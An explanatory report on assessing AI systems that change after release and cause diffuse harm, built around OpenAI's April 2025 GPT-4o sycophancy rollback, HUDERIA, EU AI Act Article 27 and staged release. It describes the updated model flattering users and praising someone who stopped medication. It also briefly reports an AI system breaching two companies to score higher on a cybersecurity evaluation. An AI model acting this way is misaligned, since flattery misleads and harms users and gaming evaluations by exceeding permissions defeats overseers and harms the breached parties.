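# Impact assessment for AI systems that change after release and cause diffuse harm

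## Why one assessment before release is not enough

An impact assessment of an AI system documents whom the system may affect, how severe and how likely the effects are, and what its makers or users will do about them. It is usually done once, before release. This suits a product that stays the same and harms people in ways they notice. But companies keep changing many AI systems, such as chatbots, after release, and some of the harm these systems cause is too slight for any one person to notice, even though it affects millions.

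OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT changed the system after release and caused diffuse harm. OpenAI published two accounts of the update within days of withdrawing it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model and that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how OpenAI makes such updates. Engineers take a model that has finished its general training and train it further, first on examples of ideal replies and then by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals represent different things OpenAI wants, such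 as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI combined several candidate improvements meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

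OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model through prepared datasets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged it. The only bad sign was that some of the expert testers who talk with each candidate model said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the test results and decided to launch the update.

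Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate version too prone to prolonging conversations and validating the user. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Four said that people with the winning version in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily, a measure that had become important to the product team. Both accounts indicate that some testers had doubts and that OpenAI gave more weight to favourable metrics.

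OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users started complaining immediately. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Another said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. CNN reported this second exchange, and *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* (The Future Society, 2025) retells it. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

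The rollback undid one update but left in place an earlier shift toward sycophancy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those included the restored version, which dated from late March. Since March, he had been receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the late March version because going further back would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

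OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, deception and reliability, as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests, proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the next main model, reports the first results. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive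 conversations*, 2025), and it has since described evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

Each of these tests covers a kind of failure that had already appeared in use. Some of the delay was avoidable, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. The episode is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen the problem, but it is better evidence that an assessment made before release can go out of date. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and even a flawless assessment from that month would have described a version of the model that nobody was using a year later.

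The April update was not unusual in kind. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, reviewed 143 changelogs that five leading providers published between October 2023 and January 2025. It judged that 61.1 percent of the updates could raise systemic risk, for instance by adding features or capabilities, and that 4.8 percent concentrated on safety and security. It classified the updates by type of change, not by observed harm.

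### What there is to assess, and who answers for it

The two repairs of that weekend show the difference between a model and a system. On Sunday night the engineers changed the instructions but not the model, and on Monday they replaced the model. A model is the trained network, while a system, which is what people use, is the model plus its instructions, filters, tools, memory and interface. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes the same distinction. Under recital 97, in the collection *AI Act Documents*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. According to guidance from the European Commission, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, normally counts as a system because it has some form of interface.

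An AI system can change without an announced update, and even while every model in it stays the same. GPT-5 in ChatGPT has a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. The router keeps learning from signals such as which model users switch to. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, gives only a narrow view of such a system, because its behaviour also depends on data sources, other software and users who adapt to its outputs.

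*Article 3* of the Act, as the European Commission publishes it, defines two roles that recur in the law. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT. A hospital that uses it to draft letters to patients is a deployer, and a patient who asks it for advice at home is neither. A start-up that builds a mental-health assistant on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own brand is the provider of that assistant, but an update by OpenAI may change how the assistant behaves even if the start-up changes nothing.

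Testing, assessment and approval are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. A capability test measures what a model or system can do under set conditions, such as the share of coding problems it solves. An impact assessment covers what the system may do to people, which a coding score cannot show. In an approval decision, someone with the power to stop the product reviews the evidence and decides whether to allow it. Under approval regulation, a regulator makes that decision, as happens with medicines.

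In April 2025, OpenAI had plenty of test results and an approval based on its own review of the evidence, but it had done little impact assessment. It was researching emotional reliance, but by its own account that work was not yet part of its deployment process. Impact assessment can also be missing after release. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish functional audits, which check whether a deployed system still performs as intended, from large-scale impact audits, which look for unintended harm across populations and often have to follow people over time. A chatbot that users enjoy and that answers their questions correctly could pass a functional audit while doing harm that only an impact audit would detect.

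### Acute, diffuse and cumulative harm

A data breach is a typical acute harm. It has a date, a set of affected people and a record that investigators can examine. The consequences may come later, but the event gives an inquiry somewhere to start. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes this point about unauthorised disclosures.

Diffuse harm is small or uncertain for each person but spread over many people. The best-measured example is from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model judged themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise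 or otherwise mend things. In two further experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply, the drop in willingness was larger, at 28 and 21 percent.

These are stated intentions from US participants, and nobody checked whether they went on to apologise less. If even part of the effect carries over into behaviour, each user would have little to complain about and most would never know, but many quarrels could go unresolved across hundreds of millions of users. The harm would also come from more than one company, since the 11 leading models in the study affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. This largely explains the result of OpenAI's A/B test, which measured whether people liked the new version and found that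 they did.

Cumulative harm builds up through repeated use, or through many systems acting together. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and contains nothing prohibited, so a reviewer who saw any one reply would pass it. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and offer more of them, until other readings become hard for the person to consider. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), which classifies emotional harms by how long they take to develop, also has a separate category for long-term harms that arise only through gradual exposure.

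Evidence from actual use is thinner. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have increased their loneliness or resulted from it.

Diffuse harm is spread across many people, and cumulative harm builds up over time. A harm can be both, as the harm from sycophancy plausibly is, or only one. For example, if one person gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot, the harm is cumulative but not diffuse. A single misleading answer that wastes a few minutes for each of a million people does diffuse harm that doesn't build up over time.

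Diffuse harms are easy to misread at scale. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures include people who would show the same signs if ChatGPT did not exist.

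Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this kind of harm a "standing condition" because it continues at low severity across a large population, with no clear onset and no single incident to isolate. The two incident databases used in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) both define an incident as a single event, so they seldom record harm that accumulates. Public complaint did catch the GPT-4o update, but Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, note that the case was well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone and the examples were often funny. Public complaint is less likely to catch a flaw that affects a small group in an undramatic way.

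### From forecast to responsibility

Assessment of these systems has to continue after release, and the tasks follow a rough order. The first is to forecast whom the system may harm and how, and a human rights impact assessment is one established way to do this. Staged release then exposes a few people before many, so that evidence can arrive while the damage is still small. Once the system is in general use, change control determines which changes require a new assessment, but silent updates, which providers do not disclose, make this hard for anyone outside the company to check. Monitoring meanwhile collects evidence of what happens to people. Assessors still have to estimate how much of the harm the system caused, for example how many of those 1.2 million attached users would have been as isolated without ChatGPT. Without some estimate of this, no one can fairly assign responsibility among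 the providers, deployers and users who each contributed.

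## How a human rights impact assessment works

A human rights impact assessment forecasts how a project, product or policy may affect people's internationally recognised rights, such as the rights to privacy, equal treatment and social security. Oil and mining companies used the method before anyone applied it to AI. Its standard for judging harm comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company judges an impact by how severe it is for the people affected, regardless of the cost to the company. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to put right. A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become permanent if it delayed.

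The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adapts this approach to AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. HUDERIA grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights. It has no legal force, and users may reorder or skip steps. The 2026 edition adds a long set of questions and examples for the opening analysis, but the detailed materials on consultation are still to come.

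A hypothetical example illustrates the steps. A benefits office that serves 40,000 claimants a year wants to adopt an AI adviser built on a commercial language model. The adviser would answer claimants' questions about what they are entitled to and give caseworkers a provisional view on whether each applicant qualifies. Caseworkers would decide each application.

### Describing the system and asking whether to use it

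The assessment team first writes down what the system is for, what it consists of, where people will use it, how much humans will intervene and what data it will process. The team also records who is responsible for each part. In the benefits office, the model comes from an AI company, a software vendor adds the instructions and a library of benefit rules, and the office supplies its case files and caseworkers. A team that assessed only the model could miss an error caused by last year's rules still being in the library.

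Next the team looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. Some come from the setting, where many claimants are poor or ill and past decisions in the case files may have treated some groups unfairly. Others come from the design, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, and nobody can fully explain why it gave a particular answer. The rest depend on how the office will run the system, such as whether caseworkers know its limits and have time to check it. The Council of Europe warns of an "illusory" sense of oversight, where a person nominally supervises a task that the system actually carries out.

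The team uses these factors to make a first map of possible impacts. To help with this, HUDERIA lists 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the environment. The entry on health and social security covers systems that determine eligibility for benefits or detect overpayments. HUDERIA notes that mistakes in these systems can be severe and often affect people in vulnerable situations.

The team can now classify the system by risk, a step called triage in HUDERIA. If serious impacts look very unlikely, the assessment can end there. It can also end if the office drops the project as incompatible with human rights. Otherwise the team continues the assessment in as much depth as the risks justify.

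Triage includes "zero questions" about whether to use the system at all. Would existing technology or procedures solve the problem better? Are the data good enough, and does the office have the staff to manage the risks? Will the effects be fair across groups? If claimants mostly struggle with confusing forms, the office could rewrite the forms. It could also build an ordinary calculator that applies the benefit rules, gives the same answer for the same inputs and lets staff check each step. The team also has to consider what the office would lose by not using the AI adviser. An adviser that works at night and in many languages might reach people who have never claimed what they are owed.

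### Finding and consulting the people affected

The office needs to hear from claimants, people who gave up before applying, carers who fill in forms for others, and charities that help with appeals. It also needs to hear from caseworkers, since the adviser may add to their stress or reduce their professional autonomy. HUDERIA gives particular weight to people who face a disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm, or have little influence over the design.

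Before consulting anyone, team members consider how their own position limits what they can see. An official who knows the rules may read "you may not qualify" as an invitation to check, while a claimant who has already been refused twice may read it as another refusal. The team then decides what it wants to learn and how to consult people. An online survey would miss those who cannot use online services, so the office might hold meetings at a food bank or telephone people whose applications it has closed.

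Suppose advice workers tell the team that many people stop at the first discouraging answer. The original map covered wrong decisions by caseworkers, but these people would never reach a caseworker. The consultation has revealed a diffuse harm that the office's records would not show, because these people would have no refusal to appeal and would file no complaint. However, HUDERIA makes consultation optional and recommends matching the amount to the risk.

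### Rating each impact

Next, the team works out how each impact could come about and rates it on four variables. *Scale* is how serious the harm is to a person. *Scope* covers how many people the harm reaches, which groups they belong to and how long the effects last. *Reversibility* is how fully people can be restored to their earlier situation and how much effort that takes. These three make up severity under the UN principles. The fourth variable, *probability*, is how likely the impact is to occur.

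The office's ratings might look like this:

| Possible impact | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An eligible person receives a discouraging answer and does not apply | Serious for a household with little other income | Spread thinly across all claimants, for as long as the adviser runs | Back payments are possible, but most people never learn of the error | High |
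| A caseworker follows a wrong provisional view and refuses a claim | Very serious if the person cannot pay rent | Few people | An appeal can restore the benefit but may come after an eviction | Medium |
| Answers are worse for people writing in a second language | Serious | A smaller group, but a large share of it | Hard to repair without finding each person | Medium |
| Someone outside the office obtains health details from conversations | Serious | From one person to everyone who used the adviser | Nobody can make the details secret again | Low |

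The office can base some of these ratings on measurements. Suppose it runs the adviser on 1,000 past applications whose correct outcome it knows, and in five cases the adviser wrongly tells an eligible person that they do not qualify. At that rate, with one consultation per claimant, the adviser would give about 200 of the 40,000 claimants this wrong answer each year. Because the estimate is based on only five errors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 465. The test also leaves out people who never applied, and it covers only the version of the adviser that the office tested.

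HUDERIA lets users choose how to combine the four variables. They may calculate scores, draw up a matrix or rely on written rules and judgement. Whatever they choose, the Council of Europe suggests considering both grave effects on a few people and slight effects on many. This matters for diffuse harm, because if the office ranked impacts only by what happens to the worst-affected person, a small loss for thousands of claimants would never reach the top of the list. But if it only added up losses, enough minor delays could outweigh an eviction.

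Other methods assess each right separately. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for researchers who receive EU funding. It rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right and uses neither numerical scores nor averages across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). An average would let the benefits office offset a high risk to social security with a low risk to privacy, which would not help a claimant who lost the benefit. Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, released a free desktop tool in October 2026 that also keeps rights separate. It rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026).

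HUDERIA's questions on scope also cover cumulative harm, including harm that several systems contribute to. If the housing authority and the health insurer use the same language model as the benefits office, someone whose writing the model misreads may get poor answers from all three. The benefits office can note this possibility, but it needs evidence from outside the office to estimate the size of the combined harm.

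### Choosing safeguards and setting dates for review

HUDERIA's "mitigation hierarchy" puts avoiding a harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people to their earlier position, and finally compensating them where nothing else works. The office could avoid much of the discouragement by never letting the adviser tell claimants that they do not qualify. Doubtful cases would go to a caseworker. To reduce the harm from wrong provisional views, the office could have caseworkers record their own opinion before they see the adviser's. If it later found errors, it could reopen the affected claims, pay arrears, and compensate people for losses that the arrears do not cover.

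The plan names someone to carry out each measure and tells claimants how to seek a remedy. To seek one, claimants need to know that the office used AI. For its report *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and governments, interviewed two organisations that used AI to search for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin. Both said that applicants were not told about it. One pointed out that an applicant could object on appeal that officials had overlooked a source, but could not challenge the use of AI.

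Review continues until the office retires the system. HUDERIA sets no timetable, but recommends a monitoring plan for every phase and more frequent reassessment where conditions change quickly. The benefits office might review the adviser after one month and then every quarter, with an extra review whenever the benefit rules, the model or the vendor's instructions change. To know when an extra review is due, the office would need a contract that obliges the vendor to announce updates, and the vendor would need similar terms from the AI company.

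### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act turns part of this method into a legal duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment. "Fundamental rights" here means mainly the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under *Article 27*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu publishes it, the deployer must describe six things before using a high-risk system:

- the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
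- the period and frequency of use;
- the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- the arrangements for human oversight, following the provider's instructions;
- the measures it will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way to complain.

Most of the benefits office's HUDERIA work would fit under these headings. But the office could complete all six without asking whether a simpler tool would be enough, rating risks against each other, or speaking to any claimants. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, encourages deployers to involve affected groups where appropriate, but none of the six elements requires it.

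The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. According to FRA, a summary also goes into a public EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. A deployer that has already assessed the system under data protection law can refer to that work instead of repeating it. In similar cases, it can also rely on its own earlier assessment or one by the provider.

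After first use, the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed. This duty depends on the deployer's own judgement and knowledge. A benefits office that does not know about a new model version has no reason to think its description of the risks is out of date. Whether the new version is also a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment, is a separate legal question.

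### Who must comply, and whether a chatbot counts

The duty applies only to systems that are high-risk because they are used in an area listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, recruitment, policing or public benefits. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, which is also on that list. The deployer must generally be a public body or a private organisation that provides public services. The duty also covers other private companies that use a system to assess people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

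A private employer that screens job applicants with AI therefore usually doesn't have to do an Article 27 assessment, even though recruitment is a high-risk area. The benefits office does, because it is a public body and Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits. The vendor might argue that a provisional view only prepares for the caseworker's decision. The Act has a "filter" that lets providers exempt systems for preparatory or narrow procedural tasks, unless the systems profile people. FRA worries that providers will apply this filter too broadly, since they assess their own systems. In its interviews, people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

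General chatbots are harder to classify because the Act defines a system's purpose by what its provider intends. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. The system would then count as high-risk. Excluding such uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising or examples promoted them.

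Real safeguards can keep a chatbot out of the category. *Intentionality Unlocked*, by the European Partnership for Democracy, a non-profit network, cites the draft guidelines' example of a chatbot that declines to give voting advice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more weight on the user, who in its view defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose tool by choosing what to do with it. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the matter.

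Even on the Commission's reading, Article 27 would not have covered most of what happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. People who chatted with it at home were not deployers, and OpenAI was neither a public body nor a provider of public services. If GPT-4o had been classed as high-risk, Article 9 would have required its provider to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. A public office that evaluates benefit claims with a general chatbot not classed as high-risk changes the system's intended purpose, and may take on the provider's obligations as well as its own.

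### The delay and the draft template

No deployer has to comply with Article 27 yet. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls the postponement the most significant change for most businesses. The high-risk rules for AI inside products that already need safety certification begin on 2 August 2028.

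The legislators gave two main reasons: the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies. These delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In December 2025, FRA had urged providers and deployers to start preparing whatever happened to the timetable.

Systems already in use may have longer to comply. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the Act covers older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An AI benefits adviser that a public authority bought before the cut-off date and didn't significantly redesign could therefore run for years before the rules applied to it.

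On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to fill in. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the six elements, and an explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment and when. FRA contributed to it. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, the Commission will offer it as an automated online tool.

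### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has required something similar of its federal departments since 2019, under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before a department puts an automated decision system into production, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that awards points for risk and mitigation. The risk questions cover matters such as the type of decision, the people it affects, the data used and how long the effects last. The mitigation questions cover consultation and safeguards for data quality, fairness and privacy.

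The raw impact score is the number of risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 percent from that score. The result places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 percent. Level I means little or no impact, with brief and reversible effects, and Level IV means very high impact, with irreversible and perpetual effects.

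Each level has fixed requirements, including peer review from Level II up. The system may make decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The department must publish its completed assessment.

This approach has a practical advantage over HUDERIA, in which a team may rate a risk as serious and still choose its own response. A Canadian department cannot decide that a Level III system needs no human decision-maker. But small differences in points can have large consequences. A system with a raw score of 54 percent is in Level III, but enough mitigation points move it to Level II, where a human decision is no longer required. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but many of the mitigation questions are about whether the department has a documented process, and the department answers them itself.

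### What assessments have done in practice

The best-known human rights impact assessment of a digital platform was done after the harm had occurred. From August 2017, more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled Myanmar for Bangladesh during a military campaign that followed years of hate speech on Facebook. In 2018 Facebook commissioned BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess the company's impact in Myanmar. BSR based its method on the UN Guiding Principles, interviewed Facebook employees, and consulted about 60 people on two visits to the country.

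When the assessment came out that November, Facebook agreed with its finding that the company had not been doing enough to stop people using the platform to foment division and incite violence offline. BSR recommended a formal human rights policy, tighter enforcement of content rules and preparation for Myanmar's 2020 election. Facebook adopted such a policy in 2021, so the assessment seems to have had some influence on the company. But it provides little evidence about whether the method can forecast harm, because it described a disaster that journalists and UN investigators had already documented. By then, most of the harm to the people who had fled could not be repaired.

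Between summer 2024 and early 2025, shortly after the AI Act became law, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts about AI systems used in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the providers or deployers interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks.

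Some did look for bias, but with little result. One deployer in employment measured bias by gender and age, and said this raised awareness but led to no new process or policy. Nobody interviewed about public benefits mentioned the right to social security and social assistance, the right our benefits office would be most likely to affect. The sample is small and the duties did not yet apply, so the interviews describe the starting point and can't be used to estimate the rate of compliance.

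New York City has enforced a narrower duty since July 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to obtain a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6 percent, and the required notices from 13.

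These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only where a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer concluded it was exempt or ignored the law, which is why the researchers use the term "null compliance".

Enforcement did little to distinguish the two. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Article 27 has some of the same weakness, because whether a deployer must do an assessment often depends on how a provider has classified its own system.

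### Objections to the method

Critics of impact assessment often object first to who carries it out. The benefits office wants its adviser to succeed and may already have paid for it when the assessment starts. FRA found that self-assessment has limits even among willing organisations, because many worked with new technology and had few precedents to learn from. It still considers self-assessment important, but only when combined with oversight by independent bodies that have enough resources and expertise in fundamental rights. The Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the relevant documents and, in some situations, lets them request technical tests. Whether this will be enough depends partly on money, and FRA reports that some data protection authorities already struggle to find resources for their existing duties.

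A questionnaire can help organisations identify the rights at stake, though it can also encourage box-ticking. Once the Commission's template is an online form, the office could simply paste in the vendor's description of human oversight and submit it. But the organisations in FRA's study did not think more deeply without a form, and several asked for templates because they did not know which rights to consider. One expert described a model with questions about 50 rights, which starts from what the system does and in what context, and then sets aside irrelevant rights. A form like this would at least have brought social security to the attention of the people who overlooked it.

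Completing a form does not show that a safeguard works, though. FRA found that organisations relied heavily on human oversight and had few examples of effective measures to draw on. A reader of the assessment could learn more from the office's error rate on 1,000 past cases than from a page on why trained caseworkers matter.

Another complaint is that the people consulted have no power. The benefits office can hold its meeting at the food bank and then launch the adviser unchanged. HUDERIA gives claimants no veto and leaves the form of consultation to the authorities or the project team. Its defenders can reply that claimants may still change the result by supplying facts, as the advice workers did when they explained that people give up after a discouraging answer. The Council of Europe also recommends publishing the findings and action plans where appropriate, and making named people or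 bodies responsible for each measure. Claimants could then at least see which of their concerns the office had rejected. This defence is convincing only if the office consults claimants while it can still cancel the project.

The objection most relevant to diffuse harm is that a single deployer may be unable to see it. If 100 offices like the hypothetical one used the same adviser, about 20,000 people a year would receive a wrongly discouraging answer. Each office would be responsible for only about 200 of them, most of whom would never complain. HUDERIA's questions about combined effects would prompt every office to consider the problem, but none would have the others' data.

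Article 27 partly remedies this by requiring deployers to send their completed templates to the market surveillance authority. If the authority compared them, it could notice that 100 public bodies depended on one model and had described the same risk. But the templates contain forecasts, mostly made before first use. To find out how many people had lost benefits, someone would have to collect results from all the offices after release.

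## Releasing a system in stages

Forecasts made before a system is first used can be wrong, and releasing it in stages can reveal the errors while few people are exposed. A gate between stages keeps the system from going further until someone has produced specified evidence and someone else has accepted it. Without gates, staging slows the release but doesn't ensure that anyone checks the evidence before more people are exposed.

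### The four phases of drug trials

Researchers usually test a new drug on people in three phases before a regulator approves it, and often study it in a fourth phase afterwards. These are typical figures for the United States:

| Phase | Who takes the drug | Number of people | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually healthy volunteers | 20 to 100 | What dose can people tolerate, and how does the body process the drug? |
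| 2 | Patients with the condition | Up to several hundred | Does the drug seem to work, and what are its common side effects? |
| 3 | A larger and more varied group of patients | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and do the benefits outweigh the harms? |
| 4 | Patients in ordinary care, after approval | Several thousand or more | What rare or delayed effects did the earlier phases miss? |

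People outside the company can stop the drug at several points. Before phase 1 in the United States, the company must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to block the trial. An ethics committee must also approve the trial. In many large trials, an independent committee examines the results as they come in and can recommend stopping early. After phase 3, the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug. About nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 are never approved. Companies abandon some for commercial reasons, but many fail because they don't work or aren't safe enough.

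### The stages AI companies use

AI companies have no agreed set of stages, but many releases go through some version of internal use, outside testing, limited release and general release. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 followed roughly this sequence. Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the company decides at every stage whether to continue.

During internal use, employees work with the model and evaluators test it for dangerous capabilities. The company might hold the model back if it can help with serious crimes and the safeguards are not ready, or if it acts outside its permissions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a breach of two technology companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in which an AI system was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause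 model training. Evidence from a test can therefore stop the next step, but in this case other companies had already been breached. Internal use is also a poor way to look for diffuse harm, because a company's staff are few and seldom resemble its users.

Outside testers are typically specialists who try to get around a model's safeguards or look for behaviour that the company did not expect. A reliable way to extract dangerous instructions would be a reason to delay the release, and so would a pattern of bad advice, even if no existing test measures it. The testers can only advise, however, and OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

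In a limited release, the company's choice of who gets the system first affects what it can learn. Selected partners can find security flaws and help fix them. Anthropic said its model Mythos was too dangerous for public release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech*). Volunteers who opt in to an early version can report problems, but they are probably more enthusiastic and technically skilled than most users. A random sample of users is best for measuring effects, because the company can compare them with similar people who still have the old version. Worse outcomes in the sample would be a reason not to release the system more widely.

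After general release, the company can still withdraw the system or restore an earlier version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day. But a fast rollback helps only if someone notices the harm, and it can't undo what has already happened to users.

### What a trial of a given size can detect

Suppose an AI system seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, and which users it harms is a matter of chance. Each user has a probability *p* of being harmed and a probability 1 − *p* of escaping. The chance that all *n* users in a trial escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the trial includes at least one harmed user is:

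1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A trial with 3,000 users, the upper end of the usual range for phase 3, would have about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. If the company saw none and then released the system to 100 million people, about 10,000 of them would suffer the harm.

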